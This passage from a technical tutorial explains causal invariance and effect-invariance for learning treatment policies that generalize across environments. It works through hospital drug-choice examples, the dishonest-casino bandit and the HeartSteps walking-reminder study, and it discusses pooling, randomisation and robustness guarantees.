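In the other situation, an unstable feature affects the reward itself. For example, the substance the marker measures might also slow the breakdown of the drugs. Using the marker then opens the path e → X1 ← U → R, while ignoring it leaves e → X1 → R open, so the doctor can't close both paths. The same problem arises if the marker affects the response through another recorded feature, because that feature is then unstable too. An invariant set can exist only if the unstable features affect the reward solely through the doctor's use of them.

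These cases are one reason to look for a weaker requirement. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) concede that assuming the whole reward distribution is invariant may be too strong in practice, and they relax that assumption.

### What an invariant policy guarantees

Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its robust policy value, which is its lowest value over all the environments under consideration:

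V_E(π) = inf V_e(π), taken over all e in E.

Here V_e(π) is the policy value in environment e, and E is the whole collection of environments, including those with no records. "Inf" is the greatest lower bound, which for a finite collection is the minimum. When E consists of the home hospital and the region with the reversed marker, the robust value is 0.1 for the marker policy, 0.75 for the earlobe policy and 0.5 for a fixed drug.

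The doctor wants the policy with the highest robust value but has no data from most of the environments in E. Invariance removes the need for that data. Let π* be the invariant policy with the highest total value over the training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove four results about such policies, two in Proposition 1 and two in Theorem 1.

**Among policies that use only the features in one invariant set, the best policy in training is also the best in every other environment.** When patients are grouped by these features, only the mix of patients changes between environments, and the mix doesn't affect which action is best for each group. The argument also requires every group to occur in training, because the training value doesn't depend on what a policy does for missing groups.

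**Among all invariant policies, π\* has the highest worst-case reward.** This holds if every hidden variable acts directly on the reward, because the largest invariant set then contains all the others. A doctor with more features can always ignore the extra ones. By Jensen's inequality, choosing the best treatment for each patient gives an average reward at least as high as giving everyone the treatment that is best on average. The extra features don't mislead the doctor, because an invariant set predicts the reward in the same way in every region.

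**In every environment, π\* earns at least as much as the best fixed action there.** Giving everyone the same drug uses no features, so it counts as a policy on any feature set S, and π* does at least as well as every policy on its own set. This is a demanding comparison because the best fixed drug may differ between regions. In the example where average kidney function was 2 at home and −2 elsewhere, the best fixed drug changed, and the policy based on kidney function earned slightly more than the best fixed drug in each region.

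**No policy has a higher worst case than π\*.** This is the strongest claim because it also covers policies that use the marker. It requires a further assumption about the collection of environments.

### Environments in which the marker says nothing

A confounding-removing environment is one where the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. In the continuous example, this is a region with γ = 0, where the marker is pure noise. The further assumption is that every environment in E has a confounding-removing counterpart in E with the same distribution of features. So for any region the doctor might face, there is another where the files have the same distribution but the marker is unrelated to the score.

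For any policy π that uses the marker, the proof compares any region e with its matching region f. In f, among patients with the same safe features who get the same drug, those with high and low marker readings respond alike on average, so using the marker only adds randomness to the choice of drug. Averaged over the marker readings, π gives each drug with a probability that depends only on the safe features. In f, π is therefore equivalent to a randomized invariant policy, so π* does at least as well there.

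The value of π* depends only on the distribution of the safe features, which is the same in e and f. So π earns no more in f than π* earns in e. We can choose e to be the region where π* does worst, or nearly worst if no worst region exists, so the worst case of π cannot be better than that of π*.

The argument requires only that the safe features have the same distribution in the two regions, which is weaker than the stated assumption because the marker's distribution can differ. In the example, with the noise held fixed, the marker has variance 2 when γ = 1 and variance 1 when γ = 0, so the region with γ = 0 does not exactly match the home region. The conclusion still holds because kidney function has the same distribution in both.

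The same limit on the worst case can hold even if no region has a useless marker. Suppose the only possibilities are γ = 1 and γ = −1, with α = 0. These regions exactly mirror each other, so if we average any policy's values in the two, the marker's contribution cancels and the average is at most 0.798, the value of using kidney function alone. The policy's value must therefore be 0.798 or less in at least one of the regions.

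Earlier papers give similar results for prediction. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), by Christiansen and colleagues, considers a set of interventions on the inputs to a prediction. If at least one of them removes the confounding, predicting with the causal function (the function by which the inputs produce the outcome) gives the smallest possible worst-case error across the set. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) adds that, for linear models, no such intervention is needed if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

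In prediction, one confounding-removing environment is enough, whereas the bandit theorem requires a matching one for each environment. This seems to be because, when the outcome is the causal function plus noise, the causal function's error is just the noise, which interventions on the inputs don't change. A policy's reward also depends on which patients come in. If both drugs work poorly for the patients in one region, even the best invariant policy does badly there, and a confounding-removing region whose patients respond better gives no useful upper limit on the reward another policy could achieve in the first region.

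### What happens without each assumption

All four guarantees rest on the basic model, in which the reward obeys the same law everywhere and every combination of features can occur. They differ in what else they assume:

| Guarantee | An invariant set exists | Every hidden variable acts directly on the reward | Each environment has a confounding-removing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the policies on one invariant set | assumed | | |
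| At least as good as any fixed action | assumed | | |
| Best worst case of all invariant policies | assumed | assumed | |
| Best worst case of all policies | assumed | assumed | assumed |

Without an invariant set, there is no π*, and a policy that uses the features can do worse than a fixed action. In the region with few carriers, for example, prescribing by earlobe shape succeeded with 75 per cent of patients, while giving everyone the same drug succeeded with 90 per cent.

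Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which the condition on hidden variables matters. Their diagram has four features and two hidden variables that influence features but not the reward. The pairs {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are both invariant, but no set of three or more features is. Adding a feature to either pair opens a path, so the doctor has to choose between them. One pair may be more informative in training and the other in the new region, and nothing in the training data shows which will be better there. With either pair, the policy still does at least as well as giving every patient the same drug.

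The claim about all policies fails in the same diagram for another reason. None of the four features is unstable, because each belongs to an invariant pair. Every environment therefore trivially counts as confounding-removing, and the matching condition holds even if E contains only one environment. In that case, a policy that uses all four features can be better than one restricted to either pair.

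If only the matching condition fails, the doctor loses only the last guarantee. For example, if γ can only be 1 or 0.5, again with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0, both values are above the break-even point of 0.25. The policy learned at γ = 1 then has a worst case of 0.871, better than the 0.798 for the policy that uses kidney function alone.

Kühne and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prediction. They give sufficient conditions under which predicting from the stable blanket gives the smallest worst-case error of any predictor, and they construct examples showing that these conditions cannot in general be dropped.

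The doctor cannot verify the matching condition from the training records, because it concerns environments that may never have supplied any data. It is better to treat the condition as a description of the changes the doctor wants protection against. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that it holds if E contains arbitrary interventions on the features that the environment affects. A doctor who thinks the link could take any form should accept the condition, but one with good reason to believe that the link will only weaken a little should not, and in that case the theorem gives no reason to avoid using the marker.

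### A simulation with the safe feature known in advance

The simulation that compared the X2 policy with one using both features was an "oracle" experiment, meaning the researchers specified which feature set was invariant. It measures the benefit of using an invariant set separately from the difficulty of finding one.

Saengkyongam and colleagues used three actions. They drew the effects of kidney function and the genetic score under each action from a standard normal distribution, and the environment parameters γ and α from a wider one. The logging policy used both features and favoured actions with higher predicted rewards, but gave every action some chance of being chosen. They used the resulting records to estimate each action's expected reward by weighted least squares, once from X2 alone and once from both features. Each set of estimates defined a policy that chose the action with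 the highest estimate.

The results appear in two scatter plots, one for two training environments and the other for six, with no table of regrets. Each point is an unseen environment. The vertical axis shows regret, and the horizontal axis shows how far the environment's γ and α lie from their averages over the training environments.

Both plots show the ceiling on the X2 policy's regret described earlier. This ceiling does not follow from the theorem, which concerns the lowest reward rather than regret. It exists because the X2 policy makes the best use of kidney function in every environment, so its regret is only the extra reward available from the marker's information about U. Even perfect knowledge of U would add a limited amount of reward. In the earlier example with two actions, β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, that limit is 1.128 − 0.798 = 0.330 per patient, whatever γ and α are.

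The distance on the horizontal axis is a rough measure of danger. It gives γ and α equal weight, but a change in α alters average kidney function without changing the expected reward for a given file and drug, whereas a change in γ alters what the marker means. Two environments equally far from training can therefore pose very different risks to a policy that uses the marker. Averaging the training environments also hides their spread. If they had γ = 3 and γ = −3, a new environment with γ = 0 could be at distance zero while resembling neither.

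## When does a changed reward prediction leave the best action unchanged?

The guarantees in the previous section require a set of features such that the whole distribution of the reward, given those features, is the same in every environment. But to choose a drug, the doctor only needs to know which one works better for a given patient, and by how much. If the genetic variant helped patients equally on both drugs, the marker could become a misleading predictor of how well a patient will do without making the choice of drug any worse.

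### When the hidden variable drops out

Suppose the expected response has the form m(x, u, a) = f(x, a) + h(u). The drug matters through f, and the hidden variable adds the same amount h(u) whichever drug the patient takes. Averaging over the patients who share a file gives

Eᵉ[R | x, a] = f(x, a) + Eᵉ[h(U) | x].

Only the second term depends on the environment, and it doesn't involve a, because prescribers choose the drug from the file alone. Subtracting the expected reward of action 1 from that of action 0 therefore removes it:

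Eᵉ[R | x, 0] − Eᵉ[R | x, 1] = f(x, 0) − f(x, 1).

The left side is the advantage of action 0, which is the same in every environment, so the best drug for each file is the same too. A policy that uses the whole file and learns from unlimited records in one region has no regret in any other. The argument also works if h depends on both the file and U.

If carriers recover faster on either drug, a high marker reading at home predicts a quick recovery. In a region where the variant lowers the marker, the same reading predicts a slow one. A hospital there that used the marker to plan its beds would be badly wrong, but a doctor choosing between the two drugs would lose nothing.

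The causal diagram cannot show whether the variant affects the response equally under both drugs. It has an arrow from the variant to the response either way, so the graphical test always classifies the marker as unstable.

Bandit researchers have also studied this kind of reward to handle a baseline that changes from round to round. In *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018) model the reward as the sum of a linear function of the action's features, noise, and a term that depends on the context but not on the action. They call this last term confounding, although it need not come from a hidden common cause. *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles* (2022) similarly splits the reward into a "confounder model" and a "treatment effect model".

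The common term drops out of the regret, but it can still make learning hard because the learner sees only one action's reward per round and can't remove the term by comparing rewards within that round. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) describes an extreme case in which an adversary who knows the next action sets the common term to cancel that action's contribution exactly, so the learner observes only noise. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that picks actions deterministically from past data, there is a two-action problem in which it loses at least half a unit of reward per round. Their algorithm instead chooses randomly among the actions it has not yet ruled out. It then removes the bias by subtracting the average features of the actions it might have chosen from those of the action it chose.

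### A large change in prediction with a small loss

A mixed case lies between the purely additive case and the examples of the second section. Let the reward be 5U + 0.1U for action 0 and 5U − 0.1U for action 1, with the marker X1 = γU + noise and all variances equal to 1. As before, the expected value of U given the marker is X1/2 when γ = 1 and −X1/2 when γ = −1. The slope of the predicted reward on the marker is 2.55 for action 0 and 2.45 for action 1 at home, and −2.55 and −2.45 in the new region.

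The policy learned at home chooses action 0 when X1 is positive. The 5U part of the reward averages 0 under any policy. Under the learned policy, the rest averages 0.1 × 0.564 = 0.056 per patient at home and −0.056 in the new region, where the best policy would average 0.056. The learned policy's average reward there is therefore only about 0.11 per patient lower than the best policy's, even though the predictions have reversed completely.

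The same calculation works for any reward of the form (c + d)U for action 0 and (c − d)U for action 1:

| c | d | Slopes for actions 0 and 1 at γ = 1 | Slopes at γ = −1 | Loss against the best policy at γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −2.5 and −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.55 and 2.45 | −2.55 and −2.45 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 and 2 | −3 and −2 | 1.128 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.128 |

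The loss is 1.128 × d, whatever c is, so the size of a prediction failure is a poor guide to the size of a policy failure. In the last row, the slopes change by only 1, compared with about 5 in the second row, yet the loss is ten times as large. If a coin toss had decided each patient's drug, regressing the reward on the marker alone, without the drug, would give a slope of 0 in both regions. An analyst who monitored only that regression would see no change while the policy went from the best available to the worst.

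For any reward, the advantage of action 0 is

Δᵉ(x) = Σᵤ Pᵉ(u | x) · [m(x, u, 0) − m(x, u, 1)].

A change of environment alters only the weights Pᵉ(u | x), which have no effect if the bracketed term has the same value for every u. The change can therefore cause harm only if that term varies with u, which statisticians call an interaction between the hidden variable and the action. In the table, d measures this interaction.

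An interaction is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Suppose that, in the second row, action 0 also gives every patient one extra unit of reward. Its advantage is then 1 + 0.1·X1 at home and 1 − 0.1·X1 in the new region. This advantage is negative only for some readings more than seven standard deviations from the average, so action 0 is the better choice for almost everyone in both places.

In the mixed case, every patient whose reading isn't exactly 0 gets the wrong drug in the new region. The loss is small only because the two drugs differ so little. Choosing by the marker earned 0.056 more than a fixed drug in the original region, and it earns 0.056 less after the reversal. Relative to the marker's original benefit, the failure is as complete as in the last row.

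### Effect-invariance

In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam and colleagues turn this cancellation into a condition that a learner can look for in data. Take a set of features S and a baseline action, such as the old drug. Let the conditional average treatment effect τᵉ(x, a) be the average gain, in environment e, for patients with features x from receiving action a instead of the baseline. The set S is effect-invariant if τᵉ is the same function in every environment. The choice of baseline doesn't affect whether S meets this condition.

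They prove that S is effect-invariant exactly when the expected reward of giving action a to everyone with features x has the form

ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e).

The term ψ depends on the action but not on the environment, and ν on the environment but not on the action.

Any set with full invariance of the reward distribution is also effect-invariant, but the reverse does not hold. Effect invariance allows the reward's level, spread and association with the features to change, as long as the average difference between actions stays the same. It therefore allows some hospitals that the first section had to exclude because they score the response on another scale. A hospital can add ten points to every score, but it can't double the scores, because that would double the difference between the drugs. A hospital that uses a weaker preparation of the new drug is still excluded.

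Saengkyongam and colleagues illustrate the condition with a model in which e is 1 or −1 and the action A is 1 for treatment and 0 for none:

- U := noise
- X := eU + noise
- R := 2e + X + U + A(1 + X) + noise

Since E[U | X] is eX/2, the expected reward without treatment is 2 + 1.5X in one environment and −2 + 0.5X in the other. Treatment adds 1 + X in both, so the rule "treat if X is above −1" is best in both. This holds even though X is an unstable feature by the graphical test and no set of features has full invariance, because the environment affects the reward directly. With standard normal noise, the rule earns 1.20 more per case than treating nobody, while treating everyone earns 1.00 more. A cautious learner who dropped X would therefore treat everyone and earn 0.20 less per case, without gaining any protection. In one sample from this model, the paper's test of effect-invariance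 gave a p-value of 0.64 for X, while a test of full invariance gave 0.01.

They also describe when such a set exists in a structural causal model. The recorded features that alter the action's effect form an effect-invariant set if, in every environment, they are independent of the hidden variables that alter it, and those hidden variables have the same distribution everywhere. Kidney function meets this condition in the continuous example. The condition fails when the variant alters the drugs' effects and becomes rarer in another region, so effect-invariance does not generally solve that problem.

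The condition is also all or nothing. In the mixed case with d = 0.1, the marker is not effect-invariant, although relying on it can reduce the reward only slightly. A footnote in the paper mentions a weaker alternative, argmax-invariance, which requires only that the best action for given features be the same everywhere. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that this is not enough for their theorem, because their method compares policies based on different sets of features, and that comparison depends on the size of the effects.

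### Generalising without rewards from the new environment

The method assumes that the doctor has full records from the training regions and patients' files from the new region, but no responses from there. It has three steps:

1. For each effect-invariant set, estimate the treatment effects from the merged training data and choose the best action for each combination of features. Pooling is legitimate here because the effects are equal across environments.
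2. Use the files from the new region to calculate how much each of these policies should gain there over the baseline action.
3. Keep the policy with the largest expected gain.

The second step can settle the choice between the two invariant pairs in the previous section, because files from the new region show the mix of patients.

Both parts of the theorem assume that an effect-invariant set exists and that every set that is effect-invariant in training remains so in the new environment and in any other environment with the same distribution of features. The first part is that, under these assumptions, the chosen policy earns at least as much as the best fixed action in the new environment. The argument is the same as for full invariance.

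The second part concerns a worst case that differs from the robust policy value in two ways. Saengkyongam and colleagues consider only environments whose features have the same distribution as in the new environment, since the doctor has seen those features. They also measure each policy by how much it improves the reward over the baseline action, rather than by the reward itself. Otherwise, a region where everyone responds badly could determine the worst case regardless of the policy.

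No policy does better than the chosen one by this measure if the features outside some effect-invariant set add no benefit in at least one of these environments. In that environment, even the best policy that uses all the features gains no more than the chosen policy. The chosen policy gains the same amount in all of these environments, so its worst case is at least as good as any other policy's.

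This condition serves the same purpose as confounding-removing environments did under full invariance. It too can fail when the links between the unstable features and the hidden variable change only slightly.

### Adapting with a few rewards

A doctor who also has a small number of responses from the new region can do more than avoid the marker. Saengkyongam and colleagues outline an extension for this case. The effect given all the features, averaged over patients with the same features in S, must equal the effect already known from training. This constraint leaves less for the small sample to determine. If the effects are linear, the effect of action a in the new environment is

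τ(x_S, a) + θₐ · (x_N − E[X_N | x_S]).

Here x_S is the features in the effect-invariant set and x_N is the others. The first term comes from the large training archive. The files from the new region supply the expected value of x_N, and only θₐ requires new responses.

In the continuous example with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0, the doctor can learn from the training data that the advantage of action 0 given kidney function is 2·X2. The marker X1 is unrelated to kidney function, so the full advantage is 2·X2 + θ·X1, and the doctor only has to estimate θ. When γ = −1, the correct value is θ = −1, and using it raises the average reward to 0.977, from 0.798 when the marker is ignored. The estimate can be rough, because any value between −4 and 0 gives a better policy than ignoring the marker, but a positive value gives a worse one.

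Saengkyongam and colleagues expect the constraint to reduce the variance of the estimates but report no experiment on this extension. The formula also assumes that the two groups of features have additive effects. If the marker mattered only for patients with weak kidneys, for example, the linear form would be wrong.

### Testing whether effects differ

The paper gives two tests for a given set S, both written for two actions. With more than two actions, the analyst repeats the test for each action and corrects for the number of tests.

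The first, a Wald test, assumes that the treatment effect is linear in the features. It fits a regression with separate terms for the level of the reward, the treatment effect and the difference in treatment effect between environments, and then tests whether the terms for that difference are all 0. The level may be too complicated for the regression to fit correctly. To keep this from distorting the result, the method subtracts from the treatment indicator a probability that depends only on S, and reweights each record by how likely the logging policy was to choose its action.

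The second test drops the assumption of linearity. The analyst uses part of the data to fit a model μ̂ of the expected reward in each environment and a model π̂ of the logging policy. For every remaining record, with features x, action a and reward r, the analyst calculates

μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0) + 1[a = 1] · (r − μ̂(x, 1)) / π̂(1 | x) − 1[a = 0] · (r − μ̂(x, 0)) / π̂(0 | x).

The symbol 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from a predicted effect and corrects it by the prediction error for the action taken. The formula's average given the features in S equals the true effect if either model is correct. This property is called double robustness. The test checks whether this average depends on the environment.

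Saengkyongam and colleagues tried both tests on simulated data with three features, two hidden variables and two environments, using between 1,000 and 8,000 records. Of the seven non-empty feature sets, only {X2} was effect-invariant. At the 5 per cent level, the doubly robust test wrongly rejected {X2} about 5 per cent of the time in every setting. The Wald test did the same except when the treatment effect was nonlinear, which violates its assumption. When the model was fully linear, the Wald test rejected the other sets more often than the doubly robust test did. When only the level was nonlinear, the Wald test's power dropped considerably but remained slightly higher. Both tests used the true logging policy, so the simulations do not show how they perform when an analyst must estimate it.

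A set that passes may still have effects that differ by an amount too small to detect in the sample. In the mixed case with d = 0.1, for example, telling the two slopes apart takes a great many records because the 5U term adds so much variation to the rewards. Searching every set also takes much more computation as the number of features grows. In the 2024 journal version, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first discarding features that seem irrelevant to the treatment effect.

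### An application to walking reminders

The applied study uses data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, a phone app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion to be active. The reward is the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each person as an environment and kept the 27 who had used the app, with about 160 decisions each.

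They considered four features that might alter the effect of a suggestion: time of day, location, how much the person's step count had varied at that time over the past week, and how often the person used the application. No combination passed the test for full invariance at the 5 per cent level. Five passed the Wald test for effect-invariance:

| Features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
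| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every combination that included use of the application had a p-value close to 0, so the effect of a suggestion at a given level of use seems to differ from person to person. The result does not identify the cause, which could be a hidden confounder or a direct difference in how people respond to suggestions.

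To compare policies, they left out one person at a time, learned the policies from the other 26 people's data, and tested them on the person left out. They couldn't send new suggestions because the trial had ended, so they fitted a linear model to that person's records and used it to simulate 1,000 decisions. The effect-invariant policy did slightly better on average than a policy using all four features, and better for 17 of the 27 people. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the sizes of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.008.

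This is modest evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 27 tosses about 12 per cent of the time, so the low p-value depends on the sizes of the simulated differences, which come from linear models fitted to about 160 records per person. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not, because any two of the 27 training sets share 25 people. The analysis also ignores most dependence between one person's successive decisions.

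### How treatments must have been assigned

The method requires that the logging policy, which chose the treatments in the training data, used only the recorded features and chance, and gave every treatment a positive probability for every combination of features. HeartSteps meets the first requirement because the application randomized the suggestions. The theorem still holds if the logging policy changed in response to earlier results, but the two tests don't cover data collected that way.

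A hospital archive may violate the first requirement. Suppose the reward is 5U whichever drug a patient takes, but earlier colleagues could judge U and gave the new drug only to patients with U above 0. Those patients average 0.798 on U and the others average −0.798, so the new drug appears almost 8 units better although the drugs are equally good. The common term, 5U, no longer cancels because the two groups of patients differ in U. If colleagues in every region prescribed this way, the false effect would be the same everywhere, and a test of effect-invariance would not detect it.

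*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder situation for a linear treatment effect that is the same in all environments, with a separate baseline for each. The method regresses the outcome on the treatment in every environment and subtracts one regression from another. The true effect cancels, and the remainder shows how the bias from the hidden variable changes with the treatment. Adjusting for that remainder recovers the effect under two further assumptions: the treatment still varies after the adjustment, which can be checked in the data, and the differences between environments determine the whole bias, which observational data alone cannot verify. A bias that varies with the treatment but is identical in every environment violates the second assumption, so the method cannot correct the hospital example either.

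## Would more data, random actions or reweighting prevent the failure?

Assigning drugs by coin toss would have removed one drug's false advantage in the hospital archive described at the end of the last section, but it would not have made the blood marker any safer to use in another region. The usual precautions correct real faults, but they seldom address a change in the link between the marker and the variant.

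### More records and held-out tests

A small archive gives an inaccurate estimate of E[R | x, a]. More records from the home hospital make the estimate more accurate for that hospital, but no number of them brings it closer to the second region's value, which is different.

In the example with two clues, more records even make the policy worse abroad. Suppose the doctor looks at past patients whose clues disagreed and trusts whichever clue was right more often. Ten home records contain about three such patients, and with three there is a 16 per cent chance that the earlobes were right more often by luck. On average, the policy then succeeds with 88 per cent of patients at home and 20 per cent in the region with the reversed marker. Seventy records contain about 21 such patients, which reduces the chance that the doctor trusts the earlobes to below 1 per cent. Success at home therefore rises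 to 90 per cent, while success abroad falls to just over 10 per cent.

Analysts usually also test the policy on records they set aside, which can show whether it has learned patterns that appear in the training sample only by chance. On held-out records from the home hospital, however, the marker policy scores about 0.9 and the earlobe policy about 0.75, so analysts using this test would choose the marker policy, which is the better one for that hospital.

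*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports simulations in which testing under training conditions did not reveal the problem. In imitation learning, a program copies an expert's recorded actions without seeing any rewards. In one task, an ant-shaped robot has to cross a maze in a wind that the program can't observe. The wind pushes the robot and also deflects a compass that the program can read. While the wind had the same distribution as in training, programs that used the compass did about as well as programs that left it out, and sometimes better. After the wind changed, all four methods that used the compass had a success rate of 0 in the medium-sized maze. Without the compass, the same methods reached the goal in 74 to 91 per cent of attempts.

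The difference was much smaller in the hardest task, a humanoid robot in a large maze. The best method without the misleading sensor succeeded 8 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the best method with it. The researchers designed the sensors to mislead, so the simulations don't show how often such a sensor occurs in practice. They also gave the successful methods a correct causal diagram.

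Tagor and colleagues conclude that confounding cannot be diagnosed during training. That holds when, as in their simulations, all the training data come from one distribution of the hidden variable. With records from several hospitals, the doctor can hold out a whole hospital instead of a random sample of patients, which may reveal a changing link if the hospitals differ enough. Suppose the marker is right for 90 per cent of patients in one hospital and 80 per cent in another, like colour in the training images of handwritten digits. A marker policy learned in the first hospital scores 0.8 in the second, above the earlobes' 0.75, so it passes the test and then scores 0.1 in the region with the reversed marker. The only warning is that the marker's score fell from 0.9 to 0.8 between the hospitals while the earlobes' score stayed at 0.75.

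### What random actions do fix

Randomisation removes confounding between action and reward, where a hidden variable influences both the choice of action and what the action yields. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate it with a dishonest casino. The casino has two slot machines that can sense whether a player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. It knows which machine a player will pick in each case, and sets the chance of winning accordingly:

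| Situation | Player's own choice | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. When players choose for themselves, each machine pays out 15 per cent of the time, the average of 10 and 20. State inspectors send players to a machine at random, which averages each machine's payout rate over all four situations and gives 30 per cent. This is the legal minimum, so the casino passes inspection.

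The random trial answers the inspectors' question correctly, while watching players does not. But a player can't learn from either how to win more than 30 per cent of the time, because the two machines look equally good under both methods. Bareinboim and colleagues propose stopping players just before they play, noting which machine they were about to choose, and then assigning one at random. Players win 15 per cent of the time on the machine they were about to choose and 45 per cent on the other, so they should do the opposite of what they intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if a standard bandit algorithm ignores the intention, its total regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays. With these payouts, it loses an average of 0.15 wins per play.

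*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retells the story and says the situation is far from contrived. The exact ties between the machines are an artificial feature of the table, but large gaps between observational and randomised results do occur. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes one from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study of hormone replacement therapy alongside a randomised trial. In the observational study, the therapy appeared to reduce coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among women given the therapy that the researchers stopped that arm early.

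Kallus and Zhou developed a method for archives that may contain such confounding. Analysts commonly evaluate a new policy by weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of its treatment, given the patient's file. If patients with a certain file got the new drug half the time, each of their records counts double. But if the prescriber also saw something that nobody wrote down, the true probability for a particular patient may have been higher or lower. The analyst limits this discrepancy with an odds ratio. With a limit of 2, even odds could have been anything from 1:2 to 2:1, so the probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and the weight between 1.5 and 3. The method then looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as the current standard of care, across all weights in these ranges. More data does not narrow the ranges. If the limit is right and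 there are enough records, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline.

This guarantee applies to the population that supplied the records. In the doctor's own hospital, colleagues based their prescriptions only on the file, so the probabilities estimated from the file are the true ones and the limit can be set to 1. Each range then shrinks to a single weight, and the method chooses the marker policy, as other methods do.

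### Why the sign flip survives a perfect trial

Suppose the doctor runs a flawless experiment with the two drugs and assigns every patient by coin toss. Out of 1,000 home patients, 500 have a high marker reading and about 250 of those get each drug. The old drug works for 225 of its 250 patients and the new one for 25. If a colleague runs the same experiment in the second region, the figures change places:

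| Patients | Old drug works, home | New drug works, home | Old drug works, second region | New drug works, second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Low marker | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither trial is biased. Assigning the drug by coin flip removes every arrow into it, but the misleading path, e → X1 ← U → R, doesn't pass through the drug. The link between the marker and the variant therefore doesn't change. The overall results don't show the reversal either, because each drug works for half of the patients in both places.

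Both faults can occur in the same example. If a player's intended choice of machine is recorded, it becomes a context feature that shares hidden causes (drink and lights) with the reward. Suppose a second casino has identical machines, but each player is drawn to the machine that players in the first casino would avoid. Randomly assigned players still win 30 per cent of the time on either machine. But players who follow their intention now win 45 per cent of the time, and those who do the opposite, which was the better strategy in the first casino's trial, win 15 per cent. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe the two kinds of confounding as complementary problems.

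Randomisation still helps by ensuring that the archive covers both drugs for every kind of patient, and by removing the path from the marker through the prescriber's choice, a path that can make a stable feature such as earlobe shape look unstable. A trial in the second region would also solve the doctor's problem there by supplying rewards from that region, but a doctor who has those rewards does not need to carry over the old policy.

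### When pooling works

The simplest way to use records from several hospitals is to merge them and learn one policy. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that this is enough when all the features in a patient's file together form an invariant set. This means that once the doctor has read the file, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict how the patient will respond.

Their Proposition 5 states that, under this condition, a policy that picks the action with the highest expected reward in the training environments has the highest possible robust policy value. The reasoning is short. Since the hospital adds nothing, E[R | x, a] is the same function everywhere, and averaging it over the training hospitals gives that same function again. For a patient with file x, no policy can earn more on average than

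maxₐ E[R | x, a],

because any policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of the actions. The pooled policy earns exactly this maximum for every file. Whatever mix of files a hospital has, averaging over the mix preserves the inequality, so the pooled policy does at least as well as any other policy in every hospital. It must then also have the best worst case.

Proposition 6 extends this to estimates from a finite archive. Suppose every estimate of E[R | x, a] is within c of the truth, and the doctor picks the action with the highest estimate. That action's true expected reward is at most c below its estimate, which is at least as high as the best action's estimate. The best action's estimate is at most c below its true expected reward, so the doctor loses at most 2c in expected reward for any patient. As the archive grows and c shrinks to 0, the robust value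 approaches the best possible value.

The proposition requires the estimates to be accurate for all files at once, not just on average over the training patients, because a file that is rare in training may be common elsewhere. Whether an estimator achieves this depends on the form of the reward function and on how the logging policy chose its actions. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention least squares as an example that works under further restrictions, such as linear functions, Gaussian noise and a bounded range of features.

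### Two hospitals, one marker

Now let the condition fail. Return to the continuous model, with all noise variances equal to 1 and α = 0. Two thirds of the pooled records come from a region where γ = 1 and one third from a region where γ = −1. The marker has variance 2 in both, so a reading gives no hint of where the patient comes from. The pooled estimate of the genetic score is therefore

E[U | X1] = ⅔ · (X1/2) − ⅓ · (X1/2) = X1/6.

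The pooled estimate is a third as large as the estimate from the first region alone, but it has the same sign. If β1 = β2, the policy depends only on that sign, so the pooled records give the same policy as the first region alone. Its average reward per patient is 0.564 in the first region and −0.564 in the other. Over the pooled records the average is 0.188, so a doctor who tests the policy on a random sample of held-out records from both regions will conclude that it beats giving everyone the same drug.

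When kidney function matters too, with β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, pooling reduces the damage without removing it. The policy now chooses action 0 when X2 + X1/6 is positive:

| Policy | Region with γ = 1 | Region with γ = −1 | Average over the pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the first region only | 0.977 | 0.326 | 0.760 |
| Learned from the pooled records | 0.906 | 0.647 | 0.820 |
| Kidney function alone | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

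Compared with using kidney function alone, patients in the smaller group lose 0.151 each and those in the larger group gain 0.108. The pooled average improves by 0.022 because the larger group has twice as many patients. The optimisation correctly maximised the average over the records, but the doctor wanted a policy that works well in each region.

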